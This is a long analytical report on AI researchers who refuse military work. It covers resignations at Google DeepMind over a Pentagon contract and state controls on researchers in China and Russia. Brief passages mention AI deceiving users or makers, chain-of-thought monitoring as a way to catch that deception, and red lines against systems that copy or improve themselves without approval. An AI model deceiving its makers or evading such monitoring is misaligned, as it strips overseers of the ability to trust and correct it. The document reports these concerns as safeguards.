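Turner resigned over the deal. When he published his essay in the summer, he knew of only one other person who had, René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind in London, became the third in October. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she had joined in 2023 to work on electricity grids and objected to Google's military business with both Israel and the United States. She stopped working the day after the Pentagon deal became public, using sick leave and holidays. In her farewell letter she urged colleagues to "stay human".

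Neither Dean's departure in August nor Hassabis's move from chief executive to chairman the same day should be counted as a refusal. Turner welcomed Dean's departure as honouring the 2018 pledge, but the reported reason was that he and three colleagues wanted the fun and freedom of a start-up. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, points to trouble at the laboratory unrelated to the Pentagon.

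The table also includes Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Google says it is not meant for weapons or intelligence work. In April 2024, employees held sit-ins at Google's offices to protest the contract.

| Dispute at Google | Signers | Known resignations | Known dismissals | The contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | about 4,000 | about 12 | none | Google let it lapse |
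| Project Nimbus, 2024 | nearly 200 at DeepMind | no reliable count | about 50, after sit-ins | continued |
| Pentagon deal, 2026 | over 600 | 3 | none | Google signed |

In the 2019 survey of AI researchers, 31% said they would resign or threaten to if their organisation took up autonomous weapons. If 31% of those who signed the April letter had resigned, Google would have lost about 190 people. The three who did resign were half of one percent of the signers, assuming all three had signed. Alphabet now employs about 190,000 people, so the signers would make up roughly one in 300 of its current workforce.

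The comparison is unfair in some ways. Most of Alphabet's staff do not do AI research, and Google had agreed to a contract that permits autonomous weapons, which is different from assigning anyone to build one. People may also have privately threatened to resign, or left without giving their reason. DeepMind is a closer match to the survey. According to press reports, the nearly 200 signers in 2024 made up about 5% of its staff, and the 250 who petitioned Dean in 2026 were probably a similar share. In the survey, 45% said they would sign a petition. Even signing a petition, the easiest form of refusal, was therefore much rarer than the 2019 answers suggested.

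### Leaving over the danger of AI itself

Other researchers have quit because they fear that advanced AI could one day turn against humanity. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over such dangers. In October, Bengio called on people who put safety first to leave the leading companies, including the one that had refused the Pentagon.

Unlike an engineer who quits a weapons project, a safety researcher who quits an AI company takes effort away from the precautions rather than the technology itself. Those who stay argue that the companies will build the systems regardless, that outsiders cannot properly study unreleased models, and that a less careful person would fill the post. On this view, a mass departure would leave the same AI with fewer people checking it.

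The argument is persuasive only as long as the people who stay can change something. Turner tests it against the Google deal, where the contract contained no binding limit even though several executives with public commitments on weapons were at the company. A safety team also makes its employer more respectable, which helps the company recruit and deal with governments, and the team can withdraw that respectability only by leaving. Someone who can delay the release of a dangerous model therefore has a better reason to stay than someone whose reports nobody has to read.

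Turner connects the two kinds of objection. Reading an AI's chain of thought, the working notes it writes before it answers, is one of the better ways to catch it deceiving its users. A sealed military network may have nobody trained to do this, so a contract he opposed on moral grounds could also weaken a safeguard against deception by the AI.

### What keeps people in their jobs

American and British researchers are free to organise, object, resign, travel and look for other funding. Each of these involves some sacrifice, though, and how much varies greatly between employees.

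Technology companies give researchers much of their pay in shares that vest over several years, often four. Someone with a $1.2 million grant that vests evenly over four years gives up $900,000 by leaving after one. Dean could easily afford that loss, but a new recruit with a mortgage may not be able to.

A foreign employee's right to stay in the country may depend on the job. In the United States, a worker on the usual skilled visa has up to 60 days after leaving to find another sponsor, change status or go home, and British rules are similar. AI researchers can normally find work in that time, but the most likely sponsors include OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, which have accepted similar Pentagon terms. Resigning over such terms achieves much less when most other employers have accepted them too. Turner turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team and was unemployed when he published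 his essay.

Confidentiality terms limit what former employees can say. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the practice after journalists exposed it. Ordinary duties of confidence still apply. Turner left out the details of his lunch with Dean and most of the petition's text, and says that such omissions leave him with less evidence for his case.

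The law in both countries gives little help to employees who refuse work. In most of the United States, a private employer can dismiss people for any reason that no statute forbids. Federal law protects employees who act together over pay or working conditions, but a protest against a customer is hard to classify that way. Employers must accommodate religious objections within reason, and a secular moral conviction counts only if it is as deeply held as a religious one. Since January 2026, California has protected some safety staff at the largest AI developers who report catastrophic risks, but this protection does not cover refusing work.

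British equality law also covers philosophical beliefs. A tribunal will ask whether the belief is serious and coherent, concerns an important part of human life, and is more than an opinion based on current information. A lifelong pacifist has a fair chance of meeting this test, but an engineer who objects to a single contract might well fail it. Even a protected belief does not automatically excuse an employee from assigned work. Neither Britain nor the United States has enacted the general right to withdraw on grounds of conscience that UNESCO recommends.

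DeepMind's British staff are trying to make up for this collectively. In May 2026 they launched a bid to form what would be the first union at a leading AI laboratory (Nolan 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). British unions can lawfully strike only over matters such as working conditions or the allocation of work. A union would therefore have a stronger legal basis for striking to let members decline military projects than for striking to make Google cancel a contract.

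### Pressure on the company

The American government penalised no individual researcher in these cases. Amodei kept his post, continued to criticise the government's terms and took the government to court. Turner and Liguori resigned and kept their passports. The government's measures instead threatened Anthropic's income. More than a hundred business customers asked the company what the blacklisting meant for them, and it told the court that the full measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

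Such pressure still reaches researchers through their employers. If a company can lose customers over a refusal, its managers have reason to keep objectors away from negotiations, and employees who own shares have reason to hope that nobody objects. A government can apply this pressure by putting a standard clause in every contract and conspicuously making an example of one company, without using secret police. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that American companies now risk punishment for refusing what the Pentagon wants (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

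An American company can sue the government, as a Soviet institute could not, and Lin's ruling shows that it can win. But a lawsuit takes months, and the company's rivals have to decide sooner whether to accept the government's terms. In March Turner warned Google's lawyers that if the threat to Anthropic stood, the government could use it in every later negotiation with Google. Google filed no brief in Anthropic's support and signed in April. Microsoft did file one, but by May it too had accepted terms similar to those Anthropic had refused.

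## State control of AI researchers in China and Russia

The Chinese government has placed controls on researchers themselves, mostly on their travel, whereas the American government put pressure on a company. Some of the Chinese controls appear in published law. The others are known only because unnamed people described them to foreign journalists, so outsiders cannot tell how many researchers they affect.

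### Travel controls reported by unnamed sources

In early 2025 Chinese officials were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Timsina summarised in *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (2025). Those who went anyway had to report their plans before leaving and tell the authorities on their return what they had done and whom they had met. Officials feared that travellers would give away secrets, or that a foreign government would detain one of them as a bargaining chip, as Canada had detained a Huawei executive at the US government's request. The warnings came from officials in several technology hubs, and there was no official ban (GZERO Media, 2025).

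That March, NDTV relayed a story in The Information that the hedge fund High-Flyer, the parent company of DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese AI start-up, was holding the passports of key research staff. According to The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns*, it was unclear whether the company or the state had ordered this, or how many of the roughly 130 employees it affected. Song and Guan (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, explain that an employer's custody of travel documents is legally distinct from an exit ban, which a government authority imposes and border officers enforce. Both prevent an engineer from travelling abroad, but when the employer holds the passport, the engineer has no government decision to appeal.

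In March 2026 China barred two leaders of Manus, a company that makes AI agents, from leaving the country. Manus had started in China and moved to Singapore before the American company Meta bought it for $2 billion. China's economic planning agency summoned Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and its chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing, questioned them about foreign-investment rules and then told them they could not leave China, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). Reuters' *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country amid Meta deal review* (2026) reported that they could still travel within China. A foreign ministry spokesman said he was unaware of the matter, according to Caixin's *China Says It Has No Information on Reported Exit Ban* (2026). The two men had sold a company and had not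 refused any work, but their case showed other founders that living in Singapore would not protect them if they returned to China for a meeting.

Two months later, Bloomberg's *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent* reported that some founders, researchers and executives at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed approval for any trip abroad. China had long restricted nuclear scientists, key university researchers and executives of state companies, and some private-sector AI engineers already had to report their travel plans. Officials now chose people for their importance to the country, regardless of rank or employer. The industry ministry did not respond to Bloomberg's questions.

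In September, China extended the controls to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, who must now get permission even for a short holiday abroad, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by 정 (2026) in *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한*. The Taiwanese journalist 吳 (2026), in *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批*, stresses that this is a system of approvals and not a blanket ban, and that it is unclear whether it covers the relatives of everyone on the list. When the family also needs permission, the state can stop a researcher from taking a job abroad or stop the family from following later.

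Travel controls can raise the refusal threshold, which was 33% in the earlier example of a project that relies on scarce specialists. Suppose that two in five refusers would have gone abroad, and that half of these join the project once they cannot leave. The employer then wins back one refuser in five, and the threshold rises to about 42%. The controls may also have the opposite effect in the long run. Bloomberg notes that ambitious engineers may leave early in their careers, before anyone considers them important enough to stop. *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) quotes Damien Ma, who directs the research centre Carnegie China, as telling a Singapore newspaper that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent.

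### The exit rules of September 2026

The published law is narrower than the reported practice. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued a 19-article regulation on 22 July 2026 that took effect on 15 September, according to Mok's *State Council, Regulations for the Control of Entry and Exit* (2026). Article 4 gives three grounds for stopping a Chinese citizen from leaving the country. The table follows the translation in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026).

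| Ground | Who decides | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years after the penalty ends |
| Illegal acts abroad that endanger national security and interests | A State Council department or a provincial government | Six months to three years after returning to China |
| Breaking export-control or technology-trade rules | The commerce ministry or another State Council department | No limit stated |

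The third ground, the most relevant to AI researchers, applies to a person who breaks these rules "in ways that may endanger national industrial security or technological security". Hamamoto (2026), in *China Will Restrict Exit for Technology Cases from September 15*, points out that the word "may" means officials need to show only a risk of harm. Zhou (2026), in *China's new exit and entry regulation*, notes that there is no time limit.

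Under Article 6, the deciding authority must tell the person it bans, in writing, "the facts, reasons, basis, and avenues of redress". It may withhold this notice if giving it could affect national security or a criminal investigation, so a researcher might first learn of the ban at the airport. The article does not name a body for appeals. Chinese administrative law normally lets people ask a ministry to reconsider its own decision, and then either sue or ask the State Council for a final ruling. Someone who never receives the reasons would find it hard to challenge the ban in these ways.

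Lawyers disagree about how far the regulation reaches. Song and Guan think it applies only to people who have broken a rule, and that nobody may be stopped merely because of their occupation or employer. CISTEC (2026), a Japanese body that advises companies on export controls, thinks it gives a clear legal basis for exit bans wherever national security may be at risk, even without a specific violation. The wording supports Song and Guan's reading. But the disagreement matters less for researchers because the exit law in force since 2013 already lets State Council departments stop any citizen whose departure may endanger national security or interests.

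The regulation also lacks the approval system that Bloomberg described. Song and Guan find no new general duty to get permission before a trip, and Article 4 does not mention relatives. The researchers on the reported list therefore face a requirement whose criteria they cannot look up.

Official accounts stress other parts of the regulation. The English announcement, Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026), mentions "restrictive measures" but not exit bans. A police-university professor quoted in China Daily's *China issues new regulation on exit-entry administration* (2026) presents it as protection for travellers, who made over 697 million trips across China's borders in 2025. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, said in AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that only actual cases would show outsiders how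 China uses the rules. By 6 November, Hamamoto had found neither detailed implementing rules nor a reported case.

Article 4 does not list refusing to work on a weapon among its grounds, and a researcher who refuses and stays in China has broken no export rule. The danger arises if the researcher then takes a job with a foreign competitor, because he or she carries technical knowledge across the border. Song and Guan advise companies to review such moves in advance and to keep records of what travelling staff may discuss. Employers thus have a legal reason to watch the people most likely to leave. A researcher who criticises Chinese military projects at a foreign conference and then flies home could fall under the ground concerning illegal acts abroad, if officials decided that the speech had revealed a secret.

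### Party committees, associations and money

Researchers in China who refuse work on grounds of conscience have even less freedom to organise than to travel. An association must normally find an official sponsor before it can register, and lawful trade unions all belong to a single national federation. Chinese computer scientists could not simply have started a petition like the student one that spread through American physics departments in 1985.

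Existing societies can take collective action, such as boycotting a foreign institution, when their cause suits the state. In May 2019 the China Computer Federation suspended cooperation with a branch of IEEE, a US-based engineers' association, after IEEE barred Huawei employees from reviewing papers because of American sanctions. IEEE lifted the restriction within days, after clarifying the rules with the US government.

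Chinese programmers have also protested without permission. In March 2019 some of them started an anonymous campaign on GitHub against working from nine in the morning to nine at night, six days a week. Chinese censors were reluctant to block GitHub, an American site for sharing code, because so many companies relied on it. More than 200,000 users endorsed the project page within weeks. The campaign shows that Chinese technology workers can find one another and complain about their employers. But it was about working hours, and the anonymity that protected participants would make a refusal pledge nearly worthless, because nobody could check who had signed.

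The Chinese Communist Party's rules also call for a Party branch in any workplace with at least three full members, which includes most large technology companies. At a public university, the president works under the Party committee, which has a say in promotions and appointments. At a private firm, the branch usually has much less power over daily business, though its influence varies by company. A researcher who wanted to circulate a petition would have to expect the branch to hear of it.

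University researchers depend heavily on state grants. Those in private companies have more choice, because investors and customers also pay for AI, which was not true of biology in the Soviet Union. The state has begun to narrow this choice. In late April 2026, China's planning agency and other bodies told leading AI firms, including Moonshot AI and ByteDance, to reject American money in new funding rounds unless they had clearance, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. A start-up that wanted to avoid military customers could still rely on Chinese private capital, but it could not easily turn to foreign investors who shared its objections.

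### Military-civil fusion

Military-civil fusion is the policy of joining civilian and military research so that each can use the other's technology, people and equipment. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in the mid-2010s and in 2017 took charge of a commission to oversee it. *China and AI-Military Integration* (Yuan, 2026) lists it among the main supports for the army's progress in AI, along with attention from the top leadership, research funding, and foreign technology obtained despite export controls.

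In practice, much of the policy works through procurement. In 2025 researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a study of nearly 3,000 AI-related Chinese defence contract notices from 2023 and 2024. State-owned arms groups and military institutes were the leading suppliers, but many younger private companies and civilian universities also won contracts. A firm can decline to bid, and most Chinese AI companies earn their income from civilian customers. But a 2017 law obliges organisations and citizens to support intelligence work, so a company has less room to refuse openly than Anthropic had.

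The greater difficulty for a researcher who refuses military work is that it becomes hard to distinguish from civilian work. An engineer who improves a program for spotting cracks in bridges may be helping a colleague who has a military contract to analyze satellite images. An American engineer at a company that sells general-purpose models to the Pentagon has much the same problem, although journalists and courts there sometimes reveal a contract.

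### Room to avoid military work

Chinese researchers can still stay out of military AI without announcing it, most simply by working elsewhere. Civilian technology companies have competed fiercely for the same people and have often paid much more. Employees who accept classified work need permission to travel, and limits on their travel and next job continue after they leave, sometimes for several years. A graduate who wants high pay or a career abroad has good reason to avoid such a post, whatever they think of weapons.

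In 2018, Zhang Xiaoping, a rocket-engine specialist at a state space institute in Xi'an who reportedly earned about 120,000 yuan a year, left for a private rocket company. The institute sought his return through labour arbitration, arguing that his absence could affect China's plans for landing people on the Moon. After its filing spread online, many readers asked why someone so important had been paid so little. Zhang left for a better job and made no moral objection, but an employer that depends on a few specialists would face the same trouble if they left for reasons of conscience.

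AI researchers also move between firms. Zhou Chang, who led the technical work on Alibaba's main language models, left for ByteDance in 2024, and Alibaba began proceedings against him over a non-compete agreement. Chinese law allows such agreements to last up to two years, so changing firms carries some risk. Still, an engineer who dislikes a contract can leave, give salary as the reason, and keep working in the field, which was nearly impossible for a Soviet physicist.

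China's military literature shows that people inside the system have doubts about AI. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024), a CSET study, reviewed 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and analysed 59 that discussed obstacles. Twenty of the 59 came from authors attached to the armed forces and 16 from the defence industry. Many of the authors worried that insufficiently trustworthy AI might kill civilians, hit friendly forces, or start or widen a war. Some articles also mentioned workforce problems, which Bresnick did not analyse.

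The doubts are real, but they are not refusals. An officer who writes that a targeting system is unreliable is usually asking for better tests and sensors, and will have less to object to once the system works. Amodei made a similar argument about Claude's reliability. Bresnick also warns that criticising the army can damage a career, so authors may have phrased criticism as recommendations, and censors may have removed the boldest articles. More fundamental objections could therefore exist unpublished.

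The clearest recorded refusals from mainland China are about six signatures on the 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons. The list does not show whether any signatory has turned down a project. There is no well-known Chinese counterpart to Turner or Liguori, who resigned from Google DeepMind and published their reasons. A Chinese researcher who turned down a military contract would have every reason to keep it private, so the lack of famous cases is weak evidence about how many refusals there have been.

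### What Chinese scientists sign

Chinese scientists have been much more visible in warnings about advanced AI. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in Britain in October 2023, bring together senior Chinese and Western researchers. Their leading figures include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese company Baidu. Later meetings took place in Beijing and Venice in 2024 and in Shanghai in 2025. Invited participants talk privately and then publish a joint statement.

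The Beijing statement of March 2024 proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross. For example, no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, help people build weapons of mass destruction, or deceive its makers about whether it can cross such a line. The Shanghai statement asked governments to make developers show their systems are safe before releasing them, and to agree on red lines that others can verify.

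The table sorts the main statements by what they require of a signer. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) records that Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed both 2023 statements.

| Statement | Signers from China include | What it asks | Promise about own work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons pledge, 2018 | Yi Zeng | Laws against the weapons | Yes, not to take part in or support them |
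| Letter on a pause, March 2023 | Yi Zeng | A six-month halt to training the largest models | None |
| Statement on AI risk, May 2023 | Yi Zeng | Priority for reducing the risk of extinction | None |
| International Dialogues, Beijing, 2024 | Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang | Red lines for AI systems | None |
| Statement on superintelligence, 2025 | Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang | A ban until it is safe and the public accepts it | None |

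Only the 2018 pledge commits signers to refuse anything. The 2025 statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Someone who signed it could still work on a larger model without breaking their word. The red lines are slightly more demanding in practice, because colleagues abroad could cite the Beijing text against a signer whose own laboratory built a system that improved itself without approval.

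Chinese scientists have an obvious reason to prefer calls for international rules to refusal pledges. The Chinese government says it wants such rules too, while a refusal pledge may rule out work the state wants done. But the same preference is common in free countries. The AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* did not give up any work either, and most of them had far less to fear.

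Not all prominent Chinese researchers want restraint. In 2023 Song-Chun Zhu, who had returned from the University of California to lead an AI institute in Beijing, proposed that China pursue general AI with the determination it once gave to its atomic bomb, hydrogen bomb and first satellite. Yao and Zhu both have high standing in Beijing, so it is hard to speak of a single Chinese scientific opinion on restraint.

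### Whether officials listen

Some Western supporters of an international agreement believe that China's leaders listen to scientists like Yao. In July 2026 MIRI, an American institute worried about superintelligence, gathered evidence that gives this view some support. That month Xi told a conference in Shanghai that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" over AI. Yao, Yi Zeng and the policy scholar Xue Lan, who have all warned publicly about very advanced AI, help lead China's AI safety institute. In 2025 Yao said that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". In April 2026 Yi Zeng and Xue Lan joined a public panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders, where Zeng said that nobody had a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough. Chinese scientists evidently have real freedom to say that AI in general is dangerous.

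Agreement between a leader and a scientist does not show who persuaded whom. MIRI collected encouraging statements and left out discouraging ones. Officials also choose who leads an institute, and presumably prefer people whose views they can live with. Stronger evidence of scientists' influence would be a government giving up something it wanted after scientists asked it to. The best candidate may be Xi's agreement with President Biden in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Scientists in both countries had warned about this danger, but no general wants to lose control of a nuclear arsenal, so the agreement required little sacrifice. The Chinese rejection of a slowdown in September 2026 suggests that scientists have limited influence.

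These scientists probably help shape how Chinese leaders talk about AI risk. They could become important if Beijing wanted an agreement, as Soviet delegates to Pugwash did before the 1972 treaty. Nobody has shown that their advice has slowed a Chinese AI system, civilian or military. The government must approve their travel, so it has a say in who attends dialogues abroad. Holding some meetings in China partly avoids this problem, but the government can then refuse visas to foreign critics.

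### The Russian letter against the war

Since 2022, most Russian scientists have had the opposite difficulty, because they could leave the country but could not safely speak out in it. On 24 February, the day Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a group of Russian scientists and science journalists published an open letter in the science newspaper *Troitsky Variant*. The letter held Russia entirely responsible for the war and demanded an immediate halt to it. More than 7,000 people eventually signed, and thousands of Russian technology workers signed a similar letter.

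The scientists' letter was a brave act of what Hirschman called voice. It was not a refusal pledge, because the signers did not promise to stop working for the armed forces, and many had never worked for them. They also had very little time to turn it into something more before 4 March, when the government made spreading "false information" about the army a crime punishable by up to 15 years in prison.

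On the same day, the Russian Union of Rectors published a statement, signed by more than 180 university heads, supporting the president and the army. As with the Soviet scientists' statement of 1957, the signatures do not show what each rector believed, because rectors depend on the state for their posts. Some rectors surely agreed with the war, as did some of their staff. A university could have a rector who publicly supported the invasion and professors who had signed against it a week earlier.

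### Who left and who could not

Russia kept its borders open to most technical workers. In December 2022 the digital development minister, Maksut Shadayev, told parliament that about 100,000 IT specialists, roughly a tenth of the industry's workforce, had left that year and not returned, but that 80% of them still worked for Russian companies from abroad. If his figures were right, about 20,000 people, or 2% of the workforce, had stopped working for Russian companies. He had a motive to play down the losses, but remote work clearly reduced them.

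Emigration is also a poor measure of conscience. Some people left because they opposed the war, others because a foreign employer moved its staff, because sanctions had cut off their income, or because they feared the call-up of September 2022. The government tried to keep the rest with tax breaks, cheap mortgages and exemptions from military service for many IT employees, so an engineer might have stayed in the job to avoid the front.

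The people whose departure would have hurt the military most were the least free to leave. Russian law lets the state restrict foreign travel for people who have had access to important secrets, normally for up to five years after their last contact with those secrets. A programmer at a bank could fly to Yerevan in March 2022, while a specialist in missile guidance often could not. Russia's treatment of people with secret knowledge was therefore closer to China's approach. But Russia restricted people based on their access to secrets, whereas Chinese officials, according to Bloomberg, also list people in private companies for their general importance.

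### The physicists of Novosibirsk

Even loyal service did not protect scientists who had worked with foreigners. The Institute of Theoretical and Applied Mechanics in Novosibirsk studies flight at several times the speed of sound, which is essential for hypersonic missiles. The security service arrested Anatoly Maslov in June 2022, the institute's director, Alexander Shiplyuk, that August, and Valery Zvegintsev the following spring, and prosecutors accused all three of treason. In 2024, courts sentenced Maslov to 14 years and Shiplyuk to 15 after trials held largely in secret.

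Another Novosibirsk physicist, the laser specialist Dmitry Kolker, was in a clinic with advanced pancreatic cancer when officers took him to Moscow in the summer of 2022. He died two days later.

None of the three men had refused to work for the state. In May 2023 their colleagues at the institute published an open letter defending them, an unusual act in wartime Russia. They wrote that the institute had checked the men's papers and conference talks for secrets in advance. They said they no longer understood how to do their jobs, since work that the state rewarded could later become evidence of treason. They also warned that young people were leaving science.

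Outsiders cannot judge the charges because the evidence is secret. Whether or not the charges were true, a researcher who sees colleagues go to prison over approved talks will avoid foreign conferences and the people there who would have passed on news of a pledge. Foreign institutions cut many of the same ties. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology ended its partnership with the Skolkovo Institute near Moscow the day after the invasion, and CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, ended its cooperation agreement with Russia in late 2024. These steps expressed disapproval, but they also made a boycott threat like the one that worked on KAIST in 2018 less effective, since a university that has already lost its foreign partners has little left to lose.

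### Whether emigration slowed Russian military AI

The departures did not stop Russia from building weapons with more autonomy. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said that a Russian attack drone, the V2U, could search for and choose targets by itself, and that its computer was a Chinese-made board with a processor from the American company Nvidia. Ukraine has an interest in publicising such parts because it wants stricter export controls, and it is uncertain how well the drone chooses targets on its own. But the design suggests that a weapons maker can do without some of the people who left by buying general-purpose hardware abroad and adapting image-recognition software that researchers elsewhere have already published.

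Emigration may still have delayed other projects or made them worse. Its effect is hard to isolate because chip sanctions, the cost of the war and the loss of foreign partners hit the same laboratories at the same time, and Russia does not publish the staff lists or schedules needed to separate these causes. The war also helped military AI projects by giving Russian engineers money, urgent orders and a steady supply of battlefield video for training software. If the emigrants did slow military AI, they did so individually and mostly without saying so, and Russian generals never had to respond to a public demand from them.
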